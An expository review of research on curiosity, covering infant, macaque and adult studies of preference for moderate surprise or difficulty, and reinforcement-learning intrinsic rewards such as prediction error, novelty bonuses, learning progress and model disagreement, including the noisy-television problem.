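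They measured how surprising each event was by its surprisal, the negative logarithm of its probability, in bits. The probabilities came from a simple model that counts outcomes, starting with one imaginary observation of each. After four toys in a row, the model gives a fifth toy a probability of (4 + 1) / (4 + 2), or 5/6, which is a surprisal of 0.26 bits. An empty box would instead have a surprisal of 2.58 bits. After three toys and two empty boxes, another empty box has a probability of 3/7 and a surprisal of 1.22 bits.

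The infants were most likely to look away at very predictable or very surprising events, and least likely to do so when surprisal was about 1.25 bits. The effect was small. Each increase of one standard deviation in squared surprisal multiplied the chance of looking away by 1.05, and the result barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.049).

A second experiment gave stronger evidence. Thirty infants watched three boxes, each with its own toy, and the toys popped up one at a time in sequences that ranged from monotonous to irregular. The multiplier was 1.31, or 1.43 when the model based its predictions on which toy had just appeared. With the simpler model, the infants also tended to look away less as surprisal rose, which made the curve lopsided.

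A preferred level of surprisal can't fully explain how long infants watch. A toy that appears at random half the time keeps producing about 1 bit of surprisal per event, close to the preferred level, even after there is nothing left to learn. An infant who wanted only moderate surprisal would keep watching it, much as the agent with a target error of 0.5 stayed at the random light. But infants watched until the 60-second limit in only 2.4% of the first experiment's trials.

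The U-shaped curve could also come from averaging over two kinds of infant. Suppose half the infants look away from simple, moderate and complex events 5%, 10% and 40% of the time, and the other half 40%, 10% and 5%. The averages are 22.5%, 10% and 22.5%, although no infant likes moderate events best.

Piantadosi, Kidd and Aslin, in *Rich analysis and rational models*, checked for this by reanalysing the three-box data with a model that estimated a separate curve for each infant. They found the U shape within individual infants too. But each infant watched at most 32 sequences and could end each one only once, so the individual curves probably depend partly on the model's assumptions.

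Their model also allowed for forgetting, and the best fit suggested that the infants forgot quickly. The latest event counted for about 1/16 of a fully remembered one, and the event before it for about 1/81. With this much forgetting, an infant who had seen the same toy many times in a row would expect to see it next with a probability of only about 0.48. A sequence that looks monotonous to an adult might therefore remain fairly unpredictable to an infant.

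Other infant studies give mixed results. Kidd and Hayden reproduce data from a 1976 experiment by Kinney and Kagan, in which infants paid most attention to sounds that differed moderately from familiar ones. But *Edge structure influences infants' and toddlers' engagement with natural scenes* (2026) found no similar peak in attention to photographs. Older infants looked longer at scenes with more edges, which adults tend to rate as more complex, while younger infants and toddlers showed no significant effect.

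The photographs may not have been complex enough to deter the older infants, and the younger ones may not have seen all the edges clearly. The study also cites earlier evidence that the highest level of complexity infants prefer rises with age. *Attention Shifts to More Complex Structures With Experience* likewise links more experience to a preference for greater complexity. Dember and Earl predicted this kind of shift and found it in rats.

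### Monkeys that watch and monkeys that choose

*Macaques preferentially attend to intermediately surprising information* (Wu, Blanchard and colleagues, 2022) tested five rhesus monkeys on a version of the three-box test. Coloured shapes popped up from the boxes, and the monkeys received a drop of water every 1.5 seconds wherever they looked. All five turned their eyes fastest towards moderately surprising shapes.

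The results for looking away are less clear. The monkeys looked away less as surprisal rose, but there was much weaker evidence that they looked away more again at the most surprising events (p = 0.04 after controlling for other factors). When the model based its predictions on the previous shape, which had produced the strongest effect in infants, the U-shaped pattern disappeared once Wu and colleagues added those controls. The monkeys' extensive experience with tasks in which the overall frequency of an outcome mattered more than its order may explain the difference.

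Animals that look longer at something don't always act on it. In some experiments, monkeys looked longer at an unexpected event but then didn't search in the right place. In *Intrinsic recreation of moderately uncertain events in macaques*, Iki, Iwaoki and colleagues (2026) therefore let Japanese macaques produce the events themselves. The monkeys could press either of two touchscreen buttons, each of which made a cartoon puppet pop up from behind a hedge. They received no food for playing.

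One button varied the puppet's position randomly by a moderate amount. The other button made the puppet appear in almost the same place each time in the first experiment, and anywhere at random in the second. Because the monkeys already had favourite buttons, Iki and colleagues compared the monkeys' choices with those they made in sessions where the buttons only played the sound of a bell.

| Alternative to the moderate button | Chose moderate, bell only | Chose moderate, with puppet |
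|---|---|---|
| Low variation | 47.5% | 57.1% |
| High variation | 46.4% | 59.9% |

The puppet shifted the monkeys' choices towards the moderate button in both experiments, but in the sessions with the puppet, neither percentage differed reliably from 50% on its own. The effect was clearer in response times. When monkeys pressed the same button twice in a row, they were about twice as fast with the moderate button as with the low-variation one, and about three times as fast as with the high-variation one.

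The experiments were small, with only eight of the 11 monkeys playing enough to count in the first and five in the second. The moderate button was also the only one whose puppet changed its average position every five presses, so it kept giving the monkeys something new to learn. The low-variation button soon became predictable, and the high-variation button had no pattern to find. The monkeys may therefore have been attracted by a learnable pattern rather than by a moderate amount of variation.

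### Curiosity about trivia

The best-known evidence from adults comes from *The wick in the candle of learning*. Kang and colleagues asked 19 students 40 trivia questions. For each one, the students silently guessed the answer, then rated their curiosity and how confident they were that they knew it. Curiosity was highest when confidence was close to 50%. The fitted curve was

curiosity = −0.49 − 0.39P + 4.77P(1 − P)

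where P is confidence from 0 to 1, and curiosity is in standard deviations from each student's own average. This gives −0.49 for a student with no confidence, 0.51 at 50% confidence and −0.88 for a student who is certain. The estimated peak was between 45% and 55% in three-quarters of the students, so averaging over different people probably doesn't explain it.

Drive theory can explain this result as well as optimal arousal theory can. P(1 − P) measures a student's uncertainty about whether the guess is right, which is greatest when P is 50%. If curiosity is a drive to remove that uncertainty, it should also peak at 50%, even without a penalty for excessive stimulation.

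Uncertainty about the answer itself can keep rising as confidence falls below 50%. A student who gives one answer a probability of 50% and divides the rest equally among eight others has 2.5 bits of uncertainty, measured as entropy. A student who finds all nine answers equally likely has 3.17 bits, but only 11% confidence in any guess. If curiosity increased with this kind of uncertainty, the second student should be more curious, but the trivia results suggest the opposite.

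Kang and colleagues also measured pupil width, which increases with arousal, in 16 students. Just before the answer appeared, pupils were widest for the questions that the students were most curious about. This is some evidence against the idea that some questions lose their appeal by being too arousing, since those questions should have produced wide pupils and little curiosity. The test is indirect, though, because the analysis grouped the questions by curiosity instead of confidence. Grouping the most baffling questions with ones that had obvious answers could have hidden a strong response to the baffling ones.

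Curiosity also predicted learning. Twelve of the students returned one to two weeks later, and they were more likely to remember the correct answer to a question they had first guessed wrong if they had been curious about it.

### Which games people choose

Ratings of curiosity don't show what people do when they are free to choose. Baranes, Oudeyer and Gottlieb (2014), in *The effects of task difficulty, novelty and the size of the search*, studied 52 adults playing short computer games. Players pressed a key each time a moving dot crossed a line, and faster dots made the game harder. They had to play at least 70 games and for at least 20 minutes, but they could choose any games, and their pay didn't depend on their choices or scores.

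One group chose among seven games and another among 64. A third group also had 64 games, but could ask for a new pattern of dots at the same speed. All three groups tended to move from easier games to harder ones. The 64 games were arranged by speed, starting from the top left of the screen, so people may have started with the easy ones partly because they read from left to right. But the seven games were in random positions, and people still moved towards faster ones over the session.

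In the first third of the session, people were most likely to repeat games of moderate difficulty, whether they had seven games or 64 to choose from. This pattern didn't last, and later in the session those with seven games concentrated on the hardest ones. Most of those with 64 games also tried the fastest ones, in which players caught only about 10% of the dots.

The early peak fits optimal arousal theory, and the gradual move to harder games fits Dember and Earl's version. It is harder for these theories to explain why people chose impossible games. Baranes and colleagues suggest that people wanted to know the full range of games available as well as to get better at them.

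The requests for new patterns fit optimal arousal theory better. When people repeated a speed, they preferred a new pattern if the game was easy for them and the same pattern if it was difficult. This makes sense if novelty and difficulty both add to stimulation, because a new pattern makes an easy game more stimulating and keeping the same pattern stops a difficult game from becoming overwhelming. But anyone who wanted to improve would also practise a difficult pattern before moving on.

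*Leveling up fun* (2025) analyzed much larger sets of data from three video games, *Robozzle*, *Trackmania* and *Super Mario Maker*, and found that players gave their highest ratings to levels of intermediate difficulty. In *Super Mario Maker*, ratings also depended on whether a level was as difficult as players expected and on the success of completing easy levels. Enjoyment therefore depends on more than difficulty. It also differs from curiosity, since people can enjoy winning at something they already understand.

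### A rational analysis of curiosity

Dubey and Griffiths argue in *Reconciling Novelty and Complexity through a Rational Analysis of Curiosity* that curiosity can either peak at moderate familiarity or be highest for completely new things, depending on the environment. They start by asking what a person should study next if they will have to respond correctly to things they meet in the future but don't have time to learn about all of them.

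They first assume that confidence grows with exposure:

confidence = 1 − e⁻ᵏʰ

Here h is the number of times the person has encountered something, and k is how quickly they learn about it. As in Hull's formula for habit strength, each exposure adds less than the one before.

The value of everything the person knows is the chance of responding correctly to whatever comes up next. To calculate it, we multiply the person's confidence about each thing by p, the probability that this thing will come up, and add the results:

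value of knowledge = p₁ × confidence₁ + p₂ × confidence₂ + …

The person should study whatever increases this value fastest. For each thing, the rate of increase with exposure is

curiosity ≈ p × k × e⁻ᵏʰ

Dubey and Griffiths propose that people approximate this best choice through curiosity. The result depends on how p is related to h. If everything is equally likely to come up, p is the same for all things and curiosity falls steadily with exposure, so it is highest for completely new things. If familiar things are more likely to come up again, there is a trade-off, because new things offer the most to learn but will probably never matter, while very familiar things will matter but offer little more to learn.

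Suppose there are five things with k = 0.5, and one of them will come up next:

| Past exposures | Confidence | Curiosity if all are equally likely | Curiosity if likelihood is proportional to exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.100 | 0 |
| 1 | 39% | 0.061 | 0.020 |
| 2 | 63% | 0.037 | 0.025 |
| 4 | 86% | 0.014 | 0.018 |
| 8 | 98% | 0.002 | 0.005 |

Their example is someone in San Francisco, who is normally more curious about the local weather than about the weather in Kakamega, a town in Kenya. If the person is about to move to Kakamega, its weather becomes more interesting, although its novelty has not changed.

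When the likelihood of something coming up is exactly proportional to past exposure, curiosity always peaks at 63% confidence, higher than the roughly 50% in the original trivia study. But if completely unfamiliar things can also come up, the peak moves towards lower confidence. A looser link between past exposure and future likelihood could therefore explain the difference.

### Changing what people will need to know

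To test the theory, Dubey and Griffiths recruited 303 people online and gave them the same 40 trivia questions. Curiosity again peaked at moderate confidence, but the relationship was weak (r = 0.2), so confidence explained only about 4% of the variation in curiosity.

They then announced a quiz on ten of the 40 questions that paid 8 cents for each correct answer. One group was told that the quiz would favour questions they had been confident about, and the other was told that all the questions were equally likely to appear. Before the quiz, people could reveal any answer, but they had to wait an extra ten seconds for each one.

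The analysis covered 253 people, leaving out those who revealed every answer or none. In the first group, people were most likely to reveal answers when they were moderately confident. In the second group, they revealed fewer answers as their confidence rose, and the squared term was no longer significant. Both groups saw the same questions and differed only in which ones they expected to need again, so changing that expectation removed the peak at moderate confidence.

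A second experiment tested what happens when some things are harder to learn than others. In three games, 209 people had to discover sequences of one, three or six arrow keys. The formula predicts that people will move from easy games to hard ones. If k is 1 for the easy game, 0.3 for the medium one and 0.1 for the hard one, and all three are equally likely to come up, people should prefer the easy game at first, the medium game after two exposures to each, and the hard game after six.

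People first tried each game, then divided 30 practice guesses among the three as they liked. Afterwards they played one of the games for a bonus of 25 cents. The conditions and results were:

| Guesses at each game before practice | Game in the bonus round | Most practised game |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | All equally likely | Medium |
| 8 | All equally likely | Hard |
| 4 | 80% chance of the hard game | Hard |

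In every condition, people tended to start with the easy game. They shifted their practice towards the hard game when they had more experience or were more likely to need it, as the theory predicts.

The bonuses make these results weaker evidence about curiosity. People who wanted only the money would also learn answers that were likely to be on the quiz and practise the game they expected to play. Dubey and Griffiths deliberately use a broad definition of curiosity that includes seeking information for an external benefit, but most definitions exclude this. Participants in the original trivia study weren't expecting a quiz, so Dubey and Griffiths's theory explains that result only if people habitually expect familiar subjects to matter again.

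### Arousal or learning?

Kidd and colleagues acknowledge that a preference for moderate novelty could come from a preferred level of arousal, but they also suggest that infants may avoid wasting attention on things that are already obvious or too complex to understand. The shape of the curve doesn't show which explanation is right.

A better test would change arousal without changing what people know, for example by giving them a fright. If the peak depends on learning, the fright should move it only by making learning harder. The experiments with infants, monkeys and trivia questions didn't test this.

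The quiz experiment comes closer, because it changed people's choices without changing the questions. A supporter of optimal arousal theory would have to argue that the announcement changed how arousing each question was, or that the prospect of money overrode people's usual preferences. The second argument is plausible, so the experiment would be more convincing without a bonus.

*Quantifying Curiosity*, by Liquin, Callaway and Lombrozo, provides more direct evidence that people respond to what they expect to learn. They showed 101 adults a series of results from two gold mines, one more productive than the other. Each result was either gold or worthless rocks. A bandit stole the gold and left rocks 30% of the time, so rocks could mean either a poor mine or a theft. After each result, people rated how curious they were about whether the bandit had intervened.

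Liquin and colleagues calculated how surprising each result was and how much the answer would reveal about the bandit and the mine. The expected information about the mine explained 31% of the variation in curiosity by itself. Surprise explained 15% by one measure and 0.1% by another that accounted for possible theft. Expected information about the bandit and the mine together explained 32.5%, and adding surprise and general uncertainty about the mine raised this only to about 33%.

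Curiosity can therefore rise steadily with expected learning and still peak at moderate novelty, because very unfamiliar things are often too difficult to learn from. In the five-object example, an agent rewarded for learning starts with the puzzle, which has moderate error. Comparing the puzzle with the random light would show that the agent is choosing based on learning, not moderate error, because both objects have the same error but only the puzzle can be learned.

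## Random events: rewarding the size of an error or its decline

In the five-object example, an agent rewarded for its prediction errors watched the television static and had no reason to stop. Researchers call this the noisy-television problem.

Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990-2010)* describes an agent from 1990 that earned reward in proportion to its model's errors. This design assumed that the model would improve wherever its errors were large. In *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991), Schmidhuber pointed out that such an agent would concentrate on whatever was inherently unpredictable, and proposed rewarding the model's improvement instead.

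### A television in a maze

Prediction error can mislead an agent even when nothing is random. Burda and colleagues list four reasons why a model's error might be high:

- The model has seen too few similar examples.
- The outcome is random.
- The model lacks some necessary information, or is too simple for the task.
- The training procedure fails to find the best predictions the model could make.

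Only the first is a good reason to explore. *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, 2007) gives an example of the third. A robot that runs fast into a wall bounces off in a direction it can't predict. The bounce obeys the laws of mechanics, but the robot would need perfect knowledge of its own body and the wall to predict the direction. If the robot were rewarded for prediction error, it might keep crashing into the wall.

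In 2018, Burda and colleagues tested the noisy-television problem literally. They hadn't seen randomness trap their agents in ordinary games, so they built a case where it might. An agent started in the first of nine rooms in a three-dimensional maze and could earn a single point, located in the ninth. Agents rewarded only with the point never found it, but those also rewarded for prediction error typically learned to reach it every time.

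Burda and colleagues then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, but with enough training some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently. The goal was worth a point, so these agents had an incentive to leave the television. An agent rewarded only for its own prediction errors would have had less incentive to leave.

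One set of agents in this test used Pathak and colleagues' features, which don't filter out randomness that the agent itself causes. These features retain information about a new picture on the screen, for example, because it is a good clue that the agent has just changed the channel.

### Why novelty bonuses and moderate targets get caught too

A reward for moderate error doesn't solve the problem, since a light that changes at random can produce exactly the target error forever. A reward for novelty may not solve it either.

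Suppose an agent spends 100 steps walking around five rooms and another 100 watching a television that shows one of 50 pictures at random at each step. It has been in each room about 20 times and has seen each picture about twice. If the bonus is 1/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has seen a room or picture, it is 0.22 for a room and 0.71 for a picture. The agent would have to watch for about 1,000 steps in total before the pictures became as familiar as the rooms are now.

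Random network distillation has a similar weakness. Its target never changes, so the agent can eventually learn the right output for any picture it sees often enough, but a television with a large supply of pictures keeps showing new ones.

### Learning progress on a single event

Oudeyer and Kaplan write Schmidhuber's version of learning progress as

reward = error before the update − error after the update

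where both errors concern the same event. This is the reward that leads the agent from the puzzle to the hard book. Once the agent has solved the puzzle, the 0.01 it expects from the book is the best reward left, which gives it a reason to open the book again.

The errors in the five-object example are averages, and the formula can go wrong if a program applies it to each event separately. Suppose the agent predicts 0.5 for the random light and, after each event, moves its prediction a tenth of the way towards the outcome. If the light comes on, the error is 0.5 before the update. The prediction then rises to 0.55, which reduces the error on that same event to 0.45. The agent seems to have made progress of 0.05, as it would if the light had stayed off, but its average error on future events is still 0.5.

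The problem is worse for a model that memorises each event immediately. Its error after the update is always zero, so its "progress" equals its original error and the agent is again rewarded for watching static. Oudeyer and colleagues objected that the formula doesn't suit models that learn in one go, and that comparing errors just before and just after a single experience is sensitive to chance.

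Schmidhuber's 1991 design was less vulnerable to random events than the short formula suggests. A separate confidence module learned to estimate how large the model's error would be in each situation, and the reward was the fall in that estimate. If the module learns slowly, its estimate for the static soon settles near the average error, and later rises and falls roughly cancel out.

He also proposed a version in which a network learns the *average* change that an event causes in the model's predictions, and the reward is the size of that average. When the light comes on, the prediction moves up by 0.05, and when it stays off, the prediction moves down by 0.05. The average change is zero, so the light produces no reward.

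Schmidhuber tested the approach in a simulated world of 100 states, where some reactions to the agent's actions were random and others followed rules. The curious agent's error on the predictable reactions fell up to ten times faster than that of an agent exploring at random. However, random exploration is a very weak baseline, and the simulated world was very small.

His later overview sets a stricter standard, requiring the old and new models to make predictions about the same data, ideally everything the agent has observed. Suppose the light has been on five times and off five times. Moving the prediction from 0.5 to 0.55 reduces the error by 0.05 for each time the light was on and increases it by 0.05 for each time it was off, so the total progress is zero. But the test takes longer as the agent's history grows, and Schmidhuber accepts that practical systems have looked at only part of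 that history.

### Comparing similar situations

A robot with a camera almost never sees exactly the same thing twice, so it has to compare its errors across similar situations. An earlier robot by Kaplan and Oudeyer instead compared its recent errors with slightly older ones, regardless of what it was doing when it made them.

Subtracting recent error from earlier error worked well enough for a robot that could only move its head and predict where bright points would appear. When a robot has several activities, the error can also fall because it switched activities, as when it turns from a windblown leaf to a white wall. A robot rewarded this way would focus more on switching between activities than on any one of them.

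Oudeyer and colleagues solved this by having the robot sort its experiences into groups, which they called regions. Their method, Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, works like this:

1. The robot stores each situation, the action it took and the result. At first, everything belongs to one region.
2. When a region contains more than a set number of examples, the program splits it in two. It chooses the split that makes the results within each part as similar as possible.
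3. Each region has its own predictor and its own list of past errors.
4. The program calculates the progress in each region from that list.
5. The robot considers several possible actions and usually takes the one that belongs to the region with the most progress. Some of the time it acts at random.

The reward is

reward = average earlier error in the region − average recent error in the region

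Averaging reduces the effect of chance. Suppose the robot's errors on four visits to some static are 1.1, 0.9, 1.2 and 0.8. Comparing each error with the one before gives progress of 0.2, −0.3 and 0.4. Comparing the average of the first two errors with the average of the last two correctly gives zero, since both averages are 1.0.

The first test of the method used a simulated robot with two wheels in a room with a toy. The robot could make sounds, and had to predict how far away the toy would be. Low-pitched sounds made the toy move randomly. Medium-pitched sounds made it stop, so the distance depended on how the robot drove. High-pitched sounds made it jump to the robot, so the distance was always about zero. The robot was not given these rules, or even told that sound mattered more than wheel speed.

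For about 250 steps, the robot did everything equally often. The program's first split then happened to separate the low sounds from the rest. The robot concentrated on the easy high sounds until it could predict them almost perfectly, then moved on to the middle ones. It rarely made the low sounds after the first stage.

Over 100 runs, this robot learned the middling sounds about 2.6 times faster than one that acted at random. A robot that sought the largest error spent much of its time on the toy's random movements.

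### The playground experiment

Oudeyer and colleagues then put a Sony AIBO, a robot dog, on a baby's play mat with one toy it could bite and another it could hit. The robot couldn't walk, but it could turn its head, hit with a front leg, or crouch and bite, varying details such as the angle and strength of a hit. Its sensors detected only whether an object was visible, whether something was in its mouth, and whether something was swinging in front of it.

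The robot had to learn which actions worked on which toys. Hitting a toy, for example, produced a signal only if the robot was looking in the right direction, because the sensor was in its head. A robot acting at random would rarely have detected an effect.

In the run they describe in detail, the robot first acted at random and then spent a while just looking around. Next it practised biting, and then hitting, in all directions without aiming at either toy. It went back to looking, this time around one of the objects. Finally it learned to bite the toy that could be bitten and, later, to hit the one that could be hit. Nobody had programmed this order or told the robot to bite or hit anything.

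Each run on the real robot took hours, so the researchers recorded several thousand of its actions, built a simulation from them and ran the simulation 200 times. The simulated robot went through a period of repeated successful biting in every run, and of repeated successful hitting in 78% of runs. In 34% of runs, it went through the full sequence of looking around, biting and hitting aimlessly, and then biting and hitting with good aim.

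The playground was simpler than a real nursery because the toys came to rest before each new action, so nothing the robot did affected what happened later. The playground experiment shows that a progress reward can produce an orderly series of skills. But Oudeyer and colleagues compared different rewards only in the simulated room, so a novelty reward might have done something similar in the playground.

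### Optimal incongruity or drive reduction?

Oudeyer and Kaplan present learning progress as a way to model optimal incongruity, the idea that people prefer a moderate mismatch between what they expect and what they find. This idea belongs to the tradition of Berlyne's later work and of Dember and Earl. Rewarding progress produces a similar preference without setting a target level of mismatch, because the agent learns little from things that are very easy or very hard.

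The formula itself looks much more like drive reduction. It is Keramati and Gutkin's reward for a fall in drive, with error in place of hunger, so the agent gets no reward just for having a moderate level of error.

The program calculates progress separately for each subject, which is the important difference from Keramati and Gutkin's reward. Within a subject, the intermediate errors cancel out, so an agent can earn at most the part of its error that learning can remove. This is 0.5 for the puzzle, 0.9 for the book and 0 for the other three objects. When the agent turns to a new subject, its higher error there doesn't reduce its reward, so it has a reason to open the closed box that an agent reducing its total error would leave shut.

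Rewarding a decline in error also gives drive theory an answer to its oldest difficulty. Montgomery's rats, which learned one maze for the chance to explore another, would be acting sensibly if each new maze gave them new errors to reduce. But this answer gives up the claim that ignorance is unpleasant, because a progress reward doesn't penalize ignorance, and a large error that never falls brings neither reward nor penalty.

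Oudeyer and colleagues' system is designed to keep progress as high as possible. They call it a drive and compare it to the ones that keep an animal fed and warm, but no bodily drive works this way. An animal doesn't try to make its hunger fall as fast as possible, which would require getting very hungry first.

The comparison works better if the agent is treated as needing progress itself. An agent that has run out of things to learn then resembles the bored animals of the homeostatic theory, except that only learning will satisfy it, not mere stimulation such as a flashing light.

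### What progress costs

Progress is harder to measure than error because it is a small difference between two uncertain numbers. As Gershman notes, improvement is a better reward than the current level of performance, but errors in predicting sights and sounds can be very noisy. The hard book yields progress of only 0.01 at first. An agent whose estimates were off by 0.02 could easily miss this progress, and would then need a random visit to discover that the book had become readable.

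Averaging over more visits makes the estimate more reliable but slower. With the settings that Oudeyer and colleagues typically used, the program needs about 40 errors from a region to fill both averages. In the simulated room, the robot that acted at random was ahead at first, because a third of its actions were already in the most useful zone while the curious robot was exploring the easy one. The curious robot overtook it after about 3,000 actions.

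Oudeyer and colleagues also made their robots look only one step ahead, to keep the results easy to interpret. Schmidhuber objects that such a robot would prefer a little progress now to a great deal of progress later. For example, a robot in a dull corridor might keep studying a slightly interesting doorknob and never reach the library at the end. His 1991 agent could plan for delayed rewards, and Oudeyer and colleagues say their robots would be able to as well with a different learning method.

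Forgetting can create false progress. Many neural networks get worse at an old task while they train on a new one. Suppose an agent solves the puzzle but forgets it while reading the book, so its error on the puzzle rises back to 0.5. If the program compares only the errors before and after each update, it misses this rise. The agent can earn another 0.5 in reward by learning the same puzzle again, and could alternate between the two forever. Oudeyer and colleagues gave each region its own predictor partly to avoid this kind of forgetting.

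An agent that keeps a record of its past errors has the opposite problem. When it returns to the puzzle it has forgotten, its recent errors are higher than its old ones, so its progress is negative and it leaves, even though it has something to relearn. The same thing happens if the puzzle changes.

*Why learning progress needs absolute values* (Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi, 2024) argues that the usual formula may not be the best one and proposes rewarding the size of the change in error, whether the error falls or rises. This would bring the agent back to a puzzle that has changed, but it also makes the reward more sensitive to noise. If an agent's estimates of its progress on the static alternate between 0.2 and −0.2, they average zero, but their absolute values average 0.2. The program would therefore need to smooth the errors thoroughly before taking the absolute value.

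Researchers disagree about how much computation it takes to measure progress. Burda and colleagues say that measures of improvement tend to need a lot of computation and are hard to use on a large scale, so they chose a simpler bonus. *The Curious U*, a paper about theories of human curiosity, describes progress as an approximation to the best possible plan for learning that takes little computation. Both can be right, since Burda and colleagues compare progress with a single prediction error, while *The Curious U* compares it with an ideal plan that no real learner could calculate. *The Curious U* also notes that the theory has no standard definition of progress, so two experiments on it may be testing different things.

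### Subtracting the noise

Another way to deal with a noisy television is to estimate how noisy it is. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) rewards prediction error but makes allowance for the part that seems to come from randomness. ("Aleatoric" uncertainty is irreducible uncertainty, from the Latin word for a dice player.)

The experiment used agents in a simulated set of rooms. When an agent chose one particular action, the television scrambled about half of what the agent saw next. An agent that was rewarded for its raw error explored well without the television but visited far fewer places with it. The television barely affected the agent that allowed for noise.

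With a perfect estimate of the noise, this method would reduce the reward for the light and the static to zero. The hard book would still earn a reward of 0.9, because none of its error is random. The agent would stay with a book it couldn't understand, while an agent rewarded for progress would be solving the puzzle. A real agent, whose estimate is imperfect, might instead mistake the book's whole subject for noise, because the book's error stays high over many visits, as the static's does. It could then ignore the subject even after the book had become readable.

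### Rewarding disagreement between models

An agent can also train several models and earn a reward when their predictions differ. The models start with different random settings or learn from different samples of the agent's experience. If two predictions differ, at least one must be wrong, and the agent may learn which from more experience.

Suppose three models predict 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 for the random light. Their predictions have a standard deviation of 0.24, which could serve as the agent's reward. As the models train on more flashes, their predictions all approach 0.5. Once they predict 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51, the reward is less than 0.01, even though each prediction is still off by about 0.5 on every flash. The agent then has little incentive to keep watching the light, because its models make nearly the same prediction.

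The agent can estimate disagreement before it acts, from the models' predictions alone, whereas estimating progress requires a history of errors. It can therefore go straight to a place it has never been. Using several models takes more computation, however. The models may also all make the same mistake, particularly if they have the same design and similar data, and the agent then has no reason to check that prediction.

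The hard book is still a problem, because whether the agent keeps reading it depends on how the models learn and has little to do with whether the agent is ready for it. If the models can't learn anything from the book, they may keep their different initial guesses, and the agent will go on reading without learning. If they all settle on the same vague average, the agent will ignore the book.

Like a count bonus, disagreement resembles Berlyne's early curiosity drive, except that the agent earns its reward while the drive is still high.

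*Beyond Uncertainty* applies this kind of reward to the practice questions that language models write for themselves. A progress reward would instead compare the model's success before and after training on a question. A question about a coin toss would earn no reward, since the model would be right half the time both before and after. But training and testing the model separately on every question would be slow.

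### Do people follow progress?

*Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people choose activities based on how much they are improving at them. In the study, 382 people played an online game with four families of monsters. On each turn, a player chose a family, saw one of its members and guessed which of two foods it liked. The game then showed the right answer.

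In the easiest family, the monsters differed in one feature, such as the size of a flame, and that feature determined the food. In the next, they differed in two features but only one mattered. In the third, the food depended on both features, and in the last it was random.

Everyone first made 15 guesses about each family and then had 250 free choices. Ten and colleagues told 196 players to learn as much as they could about all the families, because there would be a test. The other 186 could play however they liked. The players divided their free choices as follows, where 25% would mean no preference:

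| Family | Told to learn for a test | Free to play |
|---|---|---|
| One feature | 20.6% | 33.0% |
| Two features, one relevant | 19.3% | 21.4% |
| Two features, both relevant | 23.2% | 22.2% |
| Random | 36.9% | 23.4% |

The players who were trying to learn spent the most time on the random family, where there was nothing to learn. At first sight, they behaved like an agent stuck on the random light. The players without a test preferred the easiest family and spent about as much time on the random one as they would have by chance.

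Ten and colleagues nevertheless found that the models that best predicted people's choices included learning progress. People also used how often they were right to avoid easy activities. The random family's low scores made it look like a worthwhile challenge, while the lack of improvement was a reason to leave. In the group with a test, the low scores seem to have had the stronger effect on average.

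Those players may have had good reason to persist, since nobody had told them that one family was random and they expected questions about it. The randomness would also have been hard to detect. The difference between scores in two blocks of 15 coin-toss guesses has a standard deviation of about 18 percentage points, so some players would have seen what looked like real improvement. Despite the time they wasted on the random family, 88 of the 196 mastered all three learnable families, compared with 52 of the 186 who were free to play.

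In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues let people move freely between environments that each produced a sequence of events. People were more likely to stay in an environment the more progress they were making there. When they left, they tended to choose an environment where they could expect progress, or one that looked new. Gershman cites similar findings in four-year-olds.

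Although the sequences in this experiment were noisy, people could learn something from all of them. The results are therefore good evidence that progress attracts people, but they provide little evidence about how well it keeps them from being drawn to pure randomness.

### People in a random region

In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) built the equivalent of a noisy television for people. Players moved through a network of 61 images by clicking on one of three discs below each image. Six images formed a path to the goal, and two were traps that sent players back towards the start. From the fourth image on the path, one disc led to a region of 50 images. There, two discs took the player to another of the 50 at random, and the third led back to the path.

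The players knew that there were three goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, and that they had to reach a goal five times. The path almost always led to the same goal, whose value varied from player to player. Players who found 2 francs therefore knew that there were better goals to look for, while those who found 4 francs knew that they had found the best one.

The analysis covered 57 people. During the first search, they learned to avoid the traps but not the random region. The share of their time spent in the random region rose by about 14 percentage points from the first half of that search to the second.

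After finding the goal, the 2-franc players kept exploring the random region, and their searches got no shorter from the second round to the fifth. An ideal agent seeking information gain would have learned how the region behaved and stopped exploring it, and an agent that followed learning progress should have done the same. Poor memory doesn't easily explain the players' behaviour, because 30 of the 57 could reconstruct the entire path to the goal afterwards.

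The 2-franc players had a reason to keep looking, since a better goal existed and one of the 50 images might have led to it. The 4-franc players are a cleaner test of curiosity because they could gain nothing by visiting the random region. They explored it less than the 2-franc players did, but some of them still visited it.

Modirshanechi and colleagues found that simulated agents that sought novelty behaved much like the players. With 50 images appearing at random, each stays fairly unfamiliar for a long time, as the television pictures did in the earlier calculation. The researchers had already fitted the simulation to the players' choices, so they treat the match as a check on the model rather than a successful prediction.

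People may follow progress in one task and novelty in another because the tasks give them different goals. Ten and colleagues' players could improve at each activity, while Modirshanechi and colleagues' players were looking for a place. *Novelty is not surprise* used a similar search task and also found that seeking novelty explained people's choices better than seeking surprise or uncertainty did. It suggests that people might seek uncertainty instead if asked to draw the most accurate map of the environment.
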